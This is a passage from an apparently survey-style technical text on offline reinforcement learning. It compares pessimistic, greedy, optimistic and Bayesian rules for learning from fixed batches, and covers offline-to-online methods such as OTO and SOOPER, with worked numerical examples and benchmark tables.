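If a method seldom beats the working policy, an owner might simply imitate that policy and ignore the rewards. On the NeoRL benchmark, Qin and colleagues trained six offline methods on each of the 51 tasks, and in 153 of the 306 cases the result was no better than imitation. Only CQL beat imitation by a statistically significant margin across the benchmark.

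Imitation does well there because the noise is random. If an operator takes the right turn at a junction 80% of the time, a learner that copies the most frequent choice takes it every time, without needing rewards. But if the operator takes the wrong turn 60% of the time, that learner always takes the wrong turn. A learner that uses rewards can correct this habit because the other 40% of trips ended better.

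*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with imitation, technically called behavioral cloning, in theory and in tests on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. It finds that offline reinforcement learning can do better even when an expert supplied all the data, especially if rewards are sparse or the data source is noisy. It also finds that offline reinforcement learning on noisy data from a mediocre policy can do better than imitating an expert, above all in long tasks. Noise gives the learner the comparisons it needs, and a longer task has more decisions where a comparison can improve the result.

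This conflicts only partly with NeoRL. Both sets of results suggest that rewards add little when the records contain only one consistent way of acting. An owner can check for this before training by counting the states in which two or more actions have a reasonable number of records. If there are few, SPIBB would return a policy close to the baseline anyway.

### Choosing the threshold or penalty without trials

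The NeoRL scores in the table are upper limits, because Qin and colleagues picked each method's settings by running the candidate policies in the simulator. They also tested whether they could pick policies from the data alone, using a common technique called fitted Q evaluation. It learns a policy's Q-values from recorded steps and averages them over recorded states. They used it to rank hundreds of candidate policies for a simulated walker, on nine datasets, and rescaled the true returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best 1. The policy it ranked first scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.43 for a policy picked at random. On average, its ranking did not correlate with the true one.

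This technique relies on the same kind of backup as the methods it evaluates, so a candidate that exploits an error in the data can score highly under both. In the 2022 version of *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating candidates on records not used in training, but they found that even then the existing evaluation methods could hardly select the best policy.

Another practice is to tune a method on a similar problem that has a simulator, then reuse the settings unchanged. How well this works depends on what the setting measures. RaMDP's κ is an amount of reward, so the right value changes with the rewards, the horizon and the environment. A κ of 0.003 worked on the grid but was unsafe in many of the random environments. A count threshold is a number of records, and it keeps its meaning from one problem to the next. Thresholds around 10 to 20 worked for SPIBB on the grid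 and in the random environments, and similar pseudo-counts worked for the helicopter.

A user can also choose a threshold by working out which mistakes it would allow. Suppose the best well-known action in a state succeeds 60% of the time and a rarer one really succeeds 40% of the time. The learner switches by mistake if the rarer action succeeded in more than 60% of its recorded tries. The table gives the chance of this when the rarer action has just reached the threshold, and the expected number of mistakes among 100 such actions. A higher threshold takes more data to reach, so the last column gives the number of visits to a state before an action that the baseline takes 1% of the time reaches the threshold.

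| Threshold | Chance of a mistaken switch | Expected mistakes among 100 actions | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 8.7 | 500 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.14% | 0.14 | 5,000 |
| 8.2 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | 820 million |

Going from 5 to 50 records removes nearly all mistakes of this size. The millions more that the formula requires guard against much smaller errors and much less likely batches. If even a difference of 5 percentage points would do harm, the threshold has to be in the hundreds. The calculation covers one decision at a time and ignores how errors propagate through backups, so it gives a starting point but no guarantee.

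The better the baseline, the higher the threshold should be. If the baseline collected the records, averaging their returns is enough to estimate its quality. A dialogue system that completes 30% of calls has a lot to gain and little to lose, so a low threshold is reasonable. If it completes 95%, a high threshold is better, and it may be best to keep the baseline.

A user with a small problem can also repeat the experiment of Laroche and colleagues on their own data. The user treats the estimated model as the real environment and draws a few thousand artificial batches from it, each as large as the real one and collected by the baseline. They then run SPIBB on these batches with several thresholds and compare the average results and the worst 1%. This check is weak for rare state-action pairs. If a treatment has two records and both patients lived, it never fails in the estimated model, so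 the artificial batches give no evidence of its risk. Drawing each batch from a different model that also fits the records would include that risk, since the treatment could fail in some of those models.

If the batch is large enough to split, the last step can be a test on held-out episodes, as in HCPI. With thresholds of 50, 20, 10 and 5, the user trains four policies on one part of the data and tests each against the baseline on the rest. The user runs each test at an error rate of 1.25%, which keeps the overall risk of approving a worse policy to at most 5%. The user then releases the policy with the highest estimated return among those that pass, or keeps the baseline if none does. Every extra setting makes each test stricter, so it is better to choose a few settings in advance than to search over many.

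## Whether pessimism is the best rule for a fixed batch

The guarantees for pessimistic methods do not show that other rules do worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared the main rules on one-step problems by placing them in a single family. Each rule picks the action with the highest value of

average observed reward + α/√n,

where n is the action's number of records. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound (LCB), a positive α gives an upper confidence bound (UCB), and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. Regret here is the average shortfall compared with the best action.

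### The same worst case for every rule

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records on each action and consider every possible set of true average rewards between 0 and 1. With k actions, and n_min records on the least-recorded one, they prove that the regret is at most

12·√( ln(k/δ)/n_min )

for every α between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and √(2 ln(k/δ)). (The theorem sets δ from k and n_min.) They also prove that no rule can have a worst case much below 1/√n_min. LCB, UCB and the greedy rule are therefore all minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case regret is the lowest possible up to constant and logarithmic factors.

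Suppose one action has 25 yes-or-no records and another has thousands. The rare action's average has a typical error of about 0.1, so the records can't reliably show whether that action is 0.1 better or 0.1 worse than the common one. UCB tends to choose the rare action, which hurts performance if that action is worse, while LCB tends to avoid it, which hurts performance if it is better. Neither rule has a better worst case, because the worst case is taken over both possibilities.

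The bound is loose, and the only record count that affects it is the rarest action's. The bound is 0.25 with ten actions and at least 10,000 records on each. If one action has a single record, it is about 10. Regret cannot exceed 1, so any rule would satisfy that bound. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the worst case is too weak a test to distinguish the rules.

### When each rule wins

Their example has a group of good actions, a group of bad actions, and a behaviour policy that takes only some actions often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five actions succeed 80% of the time and five succeed 30% of the time. One group has 10,000 records per action and the other has one per action. Let α be −1 for LCB and 1 for UCB.

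| Actions with 10,000 records | LCB's regret | Greedy rule's regret | UCB's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five good ones | 0 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| The five bad ones | 0.5 | Almost 0 | 0 |

An action with one record scores at most 0 under LCB and at least 1 under UCB. LCB therefore always picks an action from the well-recorded group, and UCB always picks one from outside it. The greedy rule also picks from outside it if any of the single records is a success.

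In general, LCB does well if one good action has plenty of records. UCB needs plenty of records on every action that is worse than some good one, which is harder to satisfy when there are many actions. Suppose there are ten actions with different values. Five of them, picked at random, have unlimited records, and the others have one each. LCB's regret bound is then the gap between the best action and the best well-recorded one, while UCB's is the gap between the best action and the worst poorly recorded one. UCB has the lower bound only if the five well-recorded actions are the five worst, which is one of 252 possible selections. With two actions, one of them well recorded, UCB has the lower bound half the time.

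Since bounds can differ from actual regret, Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. The share of problems on which LCB did best quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew. UCB did best on problems with 100 actions where the behaviour policy seldom took the best actions.

The odds are 1 in 252 if the well-recorded actions are a random selection. If the behaviour policy belongs to a competent operator, the odds favour LCB even more. The case that favours UCB is more plausible where existing practice is uniformly poor, or where a better treatment has only just become available.

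### No rule is best on every problem

An ideal rule would perform as well as the better of LCB and UCB on every problem. In online bandits, a single algorithm can do about as well as any other adaptive algorithm on every problem in the long run. Xiao and colleagues prove that no batch rule can have an equivalent guarantee, even up to a constant factor.

The proof uses two problems. In the first, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0, and in the second these values are swapped. Suppose each action has 18 records, and individual results vary around the action's value with a standard deviation of 1. A neutral rule, which chooses the action with the higher recorded average, picks the worse action with probability 0.00135 in either problem. A slanted rule, which chooses action 1 unless action 2's average is higher by more than 1/3, picks the worse action with probability 0.00003 in the first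 problem and 0.023 in the second. The neutral rule is therefore about 43 times as likely to err as the slanted rule in the first problem. The same is true in the second problem when it is compared with a rule slanted equally toward action 2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no rule can beat the neutral one in both problems. The factor of 43 grows without limit as the number of records increases.

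The ratio can be large even when the loss is small. With 72 records per action and a margin of a sixth, the ratio is about 770, but the neutral rule's regret is about one billionth. The losses of 0.5 in the table are a stronger reason to care which rule one uses than the theorem's result that no rule is perfect.

### Standards that favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then propose a standard that separates the rules. They divide the regret on each problem by the problem's difficulty, which is the typical error in estimating the best action's value when it is already known which action is best. In the two-group example, the observed success rate of a good action is off by about 0.003 on average after 10,000 records, and by 0.32 after one. UCB's regret of 0.5 in the first row is therefore about 160 times the difficulty, while LCB's regret of 0.5 in the second row is 1.6 times. They prove that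 LCB's ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the batch size. The ratios of UCB and the greedy rule can exceed any such limit.

LCB does well by this standard because its regret is at most twice the margin of error on the best action. This is the one-step version of the bound for pessimistic value iteration. The standard does not penalize a learner for missing a good action that the data barely cover. That suits someone who must justify a decision from the available evidence, but it is hardly an independent argument for pessimism. Xiao and colleagues present the result only as a characterization of when pessimism helps.

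Rashidinejad and colleagues favour LCB for a different reason. They restrict the problems to those in which the best action makes up at least 1/C* of the data, rather than reweighting them. With N records, LCB's regret is then at most proportional to √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms, and no rule has a better worst-case rate when C* is 2 or more. The greedy rule can fail under the same restriction, since for any batch size from 500 upwards there is a two-action problem in which its average regret is nearly 0.3.

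The two papers are consistent because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems where the best action has the fewest records, and LCB does badly on these. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude them but keep problems where a bad action has a single record whose reward is high by chance, and UCB and the greedy rule do badly on those. Suppose a batch has 10,000 records and C* is 2, so the best action has about 5,000 records. LCB's regret is then on the order of 0.014, before constants and logarithms. If another action has only one record, Xiao and colleagues' bound for the same batch is above 1.

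The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the behaviour policy took the best action often enough, which is impossible to tell from the batch alone. A hospital has good reason to use LCB if its doctors have probably used the best treatment regularly, but if they have overlooked it, LCB will not find it.

### Counting the possible gains

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, treat the batch as fixed and the true values as uncertain, with a prior that they update on the data. They seek the policy with the lowest upper bound on regret, where the bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They argue that LCB is poorly suited to this aim, because an uncertain action may turn out much better than expected as well as much worse, and avoiding it gives up the possible gain.

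Suppose action A is worth exactly 0.5, and the learner's belief about the value of action B is a normal distribution with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.2. LCB with a penalty of one standard deviation scores B at 0.35, so it picks A. The table shows the 95th percentile of each policy's regret and of its loss compared with A.

| Policy | Regret against the better action | Loss against A |
|---|---|---|
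| Always A (LCB's choice) | 0.38 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Each half the time | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Choosing at random hedges against both mistakes. Petrik and colleagues' algorithm searches for such mixtures by minimizing an upper bound on regret, and it did better than LCB in their synthetic tests.

If A is the baseline, though, LCB's choice is the only one of the three that cannot do worse than it. Always choosing B has a 40% chance of doing worse than A. With a slack ζ of 0.05, a policy can choose B at most 18% of the time and still meet the safe improvement criterion with 95% probability. In this example, aiming for low regret against the best action leads to a different policy than aiming for a small loss against the baseline.

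### Policies that adapt after deployment

So far, each rule has fixed its choice before deployment. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, point out that a deployed policy still sees what happens after each action, and can respond to it. Their Bayesian objective is to maximize

average of ρ(π, M) over environments M drawn from P(M | D),

where P(M | D) is the probability of each environment given the batch. The learner plans as if each episode took place in an environment drawn from this distribution, without being told which one. The best policy then usually depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state alone can do far worse than the best adaptive one, however pessimistic it is.

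One of their examples is a driver with many records of a city's main roads and few of a side street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street has a 60% chance of being clear, in which case it takes 15 minutes. If it is blocked, a driver who notices and turns back arrives after 40 minutes, while one who keeps trying arrives after 90. The pessimistic policy takes the main road and needs 30 minutes. Committing to the side street takes 45 minutes on average, but trying it and turning back if it is blocked takes an average of only 25.

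The APE-V algorithm trains several value functions on the same batch and starts each episode with equal weight on each. After every step, it lowers the weight of those whose predictions did not fit the observed reward and next state. The policy takes these weights as an extra input, so its behaviour changes during the episode while its parameters stay fixed.

APE-V solved 79% of new mazes after training on 1,000 others, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the gains on the D4RL benchmark as relatively minor, and suggest that its datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open. An adaptive policy also gains nothing if the batch contains no evidence that the side street exists.

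### NEUBAY and long simulations

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, released in December 2025 and published at ICML 2026, introduces NEUBAY, a method that applies the Bayesian objective with learned models of the environment. The paper first tests the idea on a two-armed bandit. All the data come from one arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. The policy then gets 100 pulls. A learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the arm in the data, while the Bayesian learner briefly tries the other arm and then settles on whichever is better.

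If the trial takes ten pulls and always identifies the better arm, the learner loses little reward by running it. When the new arm gives a reward 20% of the time, the Bayesian learner collects 47 rewards on average instead of 50. When the new arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the learner collects 90 on average.

In longer problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimates that pessimism was meant to prevent. NEUBAY reduces them by simulating many steps before it relies on a value estimate. After H simulated steps, the target for a Q-value is

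r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q(final history, next action).

Only the last term comes from the learner's own value estimates. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate in that term keeps 95% of its size after five steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512.

Model errors accumulate over a long simulation, so NEUBAY trains 100 models and stops a simulation when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the batch. It also normalizes the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. When a stricter limit on disagreement made the simulations shorter, the average score on D4RL's 12 walking-robot datasets fell from 80 to 23, with severe overestimation. NEUBAY therefore still measures uncertainty, but uses it to decide when to stop a simulation instead of to lower the reward.

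NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Cautious methods still had the highest average on every benchmark in the table.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
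| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

NEUBAY's performance depended clearly on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor behaviour policies and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This broadly fits the theory, since pessimism is most useful when the data contain one decent way of acting and little else.

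Further tests make the Bayesian explanation less certain. A version of NEUBAY without memory, which cannot adapt during an episode, scored 76 on the D4RL walking robots but scored 67 on the NeoRL ones, slightly above the full version. Adding a mild penalty hardly changed the D4RL average, while a heavy one reduced it to 57. But on one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The developers also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator.

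### Posterior sampling in 2026

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSPO, which also drops the uncertainty penalty. PSPO trains ten models and draws one at random for each simulated step. A model's weight is proportional to exp(−β·F), where F is the average squared gap between the learner's current Q-values and the backups the model implies, so models that conflict with the Q-values get less weight. The reweighting uses no new observations of the environment, so it can also favour a model that agrees with a mistaken Q-value.

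PSPO had the best score on 13 of 18 D4RL datasets and averaged 91.2, against 88.2 for the strongest competing method. Lin and colleagues call it pessimism-free, and its models predict higher returns than the policy actually earns. But PSPO is still cautious in one way, because its objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Removing that penalty lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 79% in the worst case.

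Its improvement theorem concerns the average return over the current model weights, and Lin and colleagues note that the next reweighting can undo the gain. The theorem does not compare the policy with the baseline in the real environment.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents PhyB, which combines Bayesian sampling with pessimism. For each state-action pair, PhyB keeps the k sampled models that predict the lowest next value q and weights them in proportion to exp(−q/λ). Suppose five models predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. With k = 3 and λ = 0.2, PhyB uses a value of 0.57, between the worst case of 0.5 and the plain average of 0.76. If the true environment is among the sampled models, the policy's estimated return exceeds its true return by at most λγ·ln(k)/(1 − γ) on average. Users can choose a compromise between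 averaging and assuming the worst, but they have to set k and λ and trust the set of models.

### Whether a good average keeps the promise to the baseline

A policy can have the highest average return over plausible environments and still have a high chance of falling below the baseline in the real one. In the driving example, trying the side street saves five minutes on average but has a 40% chance of making the driver ten minutes late. The safe improvement criterion limits the probability of such a loss, so a high average is not enough to satisfy it.

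However, adaptation can keep the loss small. In the two-armed bandit, suppose every success rate for the new arm is equally likely. The adaptive policy falls below the baseline half the time, but by at most 5 successes per 100 pulls, or 0.05 per pull, so it satisfies the criterion with a slack of 0.05. It fails with a slack of 0.01, because the loss exceeds that level whenever the new arm's success rate is below 40%. A designer could limit the number of trials to keep the loss within the slack, provided a single trial cannot do irreversible harm.

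This calculation needs a sound prior, which is hard to obtain for an action without records. NEUBAY derives its belief about such an action from how much networks trained on other actions disagree. Its results also vary between training runs, so an organization that deploys the policy from a single run cannot count on the average score. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, NEUBAY's average score of 106 beat the previous best of 95.5, but the standard deviation over six runs was 23, compared with 0.4 for the earlier method.

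Ni and colleagues, who argue for adaptive policies, accept that conservatism fits the safety requirements of high-stakes deployment and that some of it may remain necessary. They also say that how to provide guarantees for policies that discover good unseen actions is largely an open problem. For now, methods that compare policies directly with a baseline are better developed for users who must promise not to fall below it.

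### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimistic algorithms may also do well on benchmarks for reasons other than learning from the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on Hopper data after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and some beat policies trained with the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

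Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, pessimism biases a learner toward policies that can stay within the data for a long time, which they call a survival instinct. Second, many datasets make staying within the data a good policy. For example, a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from robots that hopped well.

Suppose every recorded reward is zero, and the robot receives a reward of −1 per step forever once it leaves the data by falling. With γ = 0.99, a policy that falls at step 100 has a value of about −37, while one that never falls has a value of 0. The learner therefore keeps the robot upright, which means hopping forwards if the data show no other way to stay upright.

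In their tests of five algorithms and about 16,000 trained policies, the effect depended on the data. It was strong on Hopper datasets in which longer episodes had higher returns. In the datasets for a simulated cheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The effect was also weaker on varied data, because they included many ways to survive, some of them bad.

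This tendency can be useful for safety. Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely leave them, whatever the reward. In a preliminary test, they deleted all recorded steps with a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialized safety methods on all but one group of tasks. The tendency is harmful if the data favour bad behaviour, because even the correct reward may then fail to produce a good policy.

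A high score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method is good at using rewards to improve a policy. The link between episode length and return may also explain part of the contrast with NEUBAY. A penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on a "medium" Hopper dataset, and Li and colleagues found that this link is especially strong in Hopper data of that type.

They recommend training each method with both the true reward and wrong ones. If a method scored 90 with the true reward and 85 with zero reward, the true reward would account for only 5 points of its score. A comparison of pessimistic and Bayesian methods would be more informative on datasets where that difference is large.

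## Moving from pessimism to optimism as new data arrive

The usual advice is optimism for a learner that can explore and pessimism for one with a fixed batch (see, for example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Many learners are somewhere in between, because they start with a batch but can also learn from the new records their deployed policy produces.

How much such a learner should explore depends on how many decisions remain. Suppose a website's current layout gets 0.5 clicks per visitor, and a new one is equally likely to get 0.2 or 0.6. If it takes 50 visitors to find out which, the test loses 5 clicks on average. Half the time, the new layout is better and gains 0.1 clicks from every later visitor, so on average the test gains more clicks than it loses only if more than 100 visitors follow.

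### How a pessimistic learner gets stuck

LCB never runs this test, no matter how many visitors are coming. Suppose the current layout, A, has 400 records averaging 0.5, the new layout, B, has none, and the margin of error is 1/√n. A's lower bound is 0.45, and B's is 0 because clicks can't be negative. LCB shows A to every visitor, so only A gets new records. After another 10,000 visitors, A's bound is about 0.49 and B's is still 0. This problem is called lock-in, where the learner avoids an action for lack of data and so never collects any.

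UCB has the opposite fault. B's upper bound is 1, so UCB shows B to the next visitor, even if no later visitors will benefit from the result.

### Regret against the best action and against past practice

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied how the two rules compare as the number of rounds T grows. They measure regret, the total shortfall over all T rounds, against two baselines. One always takes the best action, and the other is the logging policy, which chooses actions in the same proportions as the batch.

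The table gives upper bounds on worst-case regret for a batch of 10,000 records on two actions, with 9,900 on one and 100 on the other. The bounds are calculated from the formulas without their constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | UCB against the best action | LCB against the best action | UCB against the logging policy | LCB against the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
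| 10,000 | 141 | 1,000 | 141 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 100,000 | 1,414 | 10,950 |

For a single decision, LCB and UCB have the same limit against the best action, as they did for a fixed batch, but LCB's limit against the logging policy is one-ninth of UCB's. LCB's limits then grow in proportion to T, because it may repeat the same mistake in every round, while UCB's eventually grow only with √T. When there are as many new rounds as old records, UCB's limit is clearly lower against the best action and about the same as LCB's against the logging policy, given that the limits omit constants. With a million rounds, UCB's limits are lower in both comparisons.

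The better rule depends on the composition of the batch as well as the horizon. Sentenac and colleagues find that if the records are spread evenly over the actions, UCB has the better guarantees at every horizon, because it has no neglected action to explore. LCB has the advantage when the data are uneven and the policy is used only briefly. A company often doesn't know how long a policy will stay in service, so it can't pick the right rule at the start.

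### Paying for exploration out of a budget

The solution builds on an idea from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), which considers a company that wants to try new web content without its revenue ever falling more than 10% below the usual level. The company has a default action with a known average reward μ₀, and α is the share of that reward it is willing to lose. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to a budget. An untried action might earn nothing, which would remove (1 − α)μ₀ from the budget. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each use of the default adds 0.05 and a trial can remove 0.45, so nine uses of the default cover one trial.

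Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates its budget using lower bounds on the rewards of its past choices and UCB's next choice. If the budget would be at least zero, it takes UCB's choice. Otherwise it takes the default.

A simpler plan is to build up a reserve of reward first and explore freely afterwards, but its worst-case regret is larger than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to UCB's regret, proportional to K/(αμ₀) for K alternatives, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of about this size in the worst case.

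The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues, called OTO for "offline to online", has no default action with a known reward. It uses LCB's choice as the safe action, a variant Wu and colleagues had also suggested, and works out its benchmark from the batch:

- β is the average margin of error over the records in the batch.
- γ, the benchmark, is the highest lower bound in the batch minus αβ. Every LCB round therefore earns at least αβ more than the benchmark, as long as the bounds hold.

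Before each round t, OTO computes the budget

B(t) is the sum of three terms. The first is the total, over the actions taken in past UCB rounds, of each action's lower bound minus γ. The second is the lower bound of UCB's next choice minus γ. The third is αβ times the sum of the number of past LCB rounds and T − t.

OTO follows UCB if B(t) is above 0 and LCB otherwise. The last term treats every later round as an LCB round, so OTO can follow UCB now on the basis of rewards it has not yet received.

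### OTO in the first few rounds

In the website example, all 400 records are on layout A, so β is 0.05. With α = 1, the benchmark γ is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Suppose 20 visitors are coming. The table shows how OTO behaves when B gets no clicks and when every visitor who sees B clicks.

| Visitor | Budget if B gets no clicks | Layout shown | Budget if B always gets a click | Layout shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
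| 1 | 0.55 | B | 0.55 | B |
| 2 | 0.10 | B | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | −0.35 | A | 0.53 | B |
| 4 | −0.35 | A | 0.89 | B |

For the first visitor, B's lower bound of 0 is 0.40 below the benchmark, and the 19 visitors still to come add 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which leaves a budget of 0.55. Two failures use up the budget. Showing A doesn't rebuild it here, because OTO has already counted those rounds, so the remaining visitors all see A. If B does well, its lower bound rises to 0.42 after three clicks, which is above the benchmark, and from then on showing B adds to the budget.

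The horizon and α both affect how much OTO explores. With only one visitor left, the budget is −0.40 and OTO shows A. With α = 0 the budget is never positive, so OTO is the same as LCB, while a large α makes it behave much like UCB. With α = 0.2, at least 46 visitors would have to be coming for OTO to show B to any of them. Sentenac and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.1 and 1.

If T is unknown, OTO starts by assuming two rounds and doubles that number whenever it is reached. With α = 1, it would first show B to the ninth visitor. If that failed, it would show B again to the seventeenth and eighteenth visitors, just after the next doubling.

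OTO guarantees, with high probability, that its average loss per round against the logging policy is at most (1 + α)β, or (1 + 2α)β if T is unknown. It also guarantees that its regret against the best action is at most about UCB's regret plus a term proportional to K·ln(K/δ)/(αβ), where δ sets the confidence level. Raising α loosens the first bound but tightens the second.

The theorem states the first limit for every round, but when T is known the proof covers only the last round. In the example, if B is worthless, OTO is a full click behind after two visitors, although the limit for two rounds would be 0.2. The version for an unknown T risks less early on, and its limit holds in every round. A company that could not survive an early loss should use that version even if it knows T, though it will take somewhat longer to find a better action. Wu and colleagues also found in their simulations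 that a method allowed to fall behind early did much better than one that had to stay above the line from the start.

### Tests on simulated and real choices

Sentenac and colleagues simulated two problems with 20 actions, each over 200 and 2,000 rounds. The data held 200 records of each of the first ten actions and none of the others. In the first problem, the recorded actions succeed half the time and the others a quarter of the time, so exploration can only lower the expected reward, and LCB did better than UCB. In the second, one unrecorded action succeeds 75% of the time. LCB never tries it and so loses an average of 0.25 per round relative to the best action. LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds, because UCB tried bad actions in most of them, but UCB did far better over 2,000. OTO began by exploring in all four cases. It switched to LCB in the three where LCB was better and never switched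 in the fourth.

Another experiment used records of mobile advertisements to imitate a company that must choose among several models for predicting clicks. The model in service had selected the ads in the batch. Six new models trained on that batch all beat it on held-out records selected the same way, but all did worse than it on an unbiased sample of ads. The new model with the lowest error on the held-out records had an error of 0.566 there and 0.640 on the unbiased sample, compared with 0.666 and 0.394 for the old model. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error gave consistently poor results in the simulated deployment. OTO came close to the better of LCB and UCB over both 3,000 and 300,000 rounds.

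With thousands of actions, trying each one even once takes thousands of rounds. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends OTO to problems where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that trying one action gives information about others. Regret then depends on the number of features rather than the number of actions. The exploration budget includes only what the learner has accumulated so far, so the learner follows LCB until the budget is large enough to explore. In a simulation with 100 actions and 20 features, the learner stayed close to LCB over 1,000 rounds, and over 8,000 rounds its regret ended up following a pattern like UCB's.

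### Exploring from a safe policy in longer problems

In an MDP, a learner can't evaluate a trial by its immediate reward alone, because an action also affects which states come next. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the budget constraint to this setting. They give two optimistic algorithms that, with high probability, never violate the constraint while learning, and prove regret bounds for both.

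A limit on cumulative loss may be too weak for some uses, because a hospital that had saved ten more patients than usual could then use a treatment that harmed later ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies a stricter rule for problems with finitely many states and actions, which requires each episode's policy to have an expected reward not much below the baseline's.

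*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that handles continuous states and actions. It defines safety as a limit d on expected total cost, such as from hitting obstacles, rather than a minimum reward. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, the prior, which can come from a batch or a simulator. At each step, a second policy proposes an exploratory action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. If the sum is below d, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the prior's action.

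Ignoring discounting, suppose d is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the pessimistic estimate for a fast turn is 5, the prior takes over. If later data reduce the uncertainty and lower the estimate to 3, SOOPER permits the turn.

SOOPER explores optimistically while staying pessimistic about the damage it might do. Its exploring policy trains inside a learned model, where it gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the exploring policy is credited with a pessimistic estimate of the prior's future reward. This encourages it to find routes that are both safe and better than the prior's.

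Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the cost limit in every episode and its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a correctly calibrated model and a safe prior. On a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward while staying within the cost limit. An individual episode may still earn less reward than the prior would have, so the result does not guarantee safe improvement under the baseline criterion.

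### Keeping cautious and bold policies in reserve

HiP3 trains a range of policies, from cautious to bold, and chooses among them only at deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* motivates this with an experiment on simulated robots. After further training, the most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the batch, but the most optimistic did best when the gravity, friction, noise and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings.

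HiP3 first tries the policies briefly in the new task and keeps the most successful ones. At every step, a state-dependent UCB rule then picks one of these to act, and HiP3 updates only that one. The table compares HiP3 with two methods that pretrain a single policy and with MBPO, which learned from scratch. All four trained online for 100,000 steps, and the scores are on the D4RL scale.

| Setting | HiP3 | Cal-QL | AWAC | MBPO, no batch |
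|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, all 12 datasets | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.6 | 71.9 |
| Changed task, all 12 datasets | 77.3 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 59.4 |
| Same task, medium and expert data | 92.9 | 104.8 | 107.3 | 71.9 |
| Changed task, medium and expert data | 82.8 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 59.4 |

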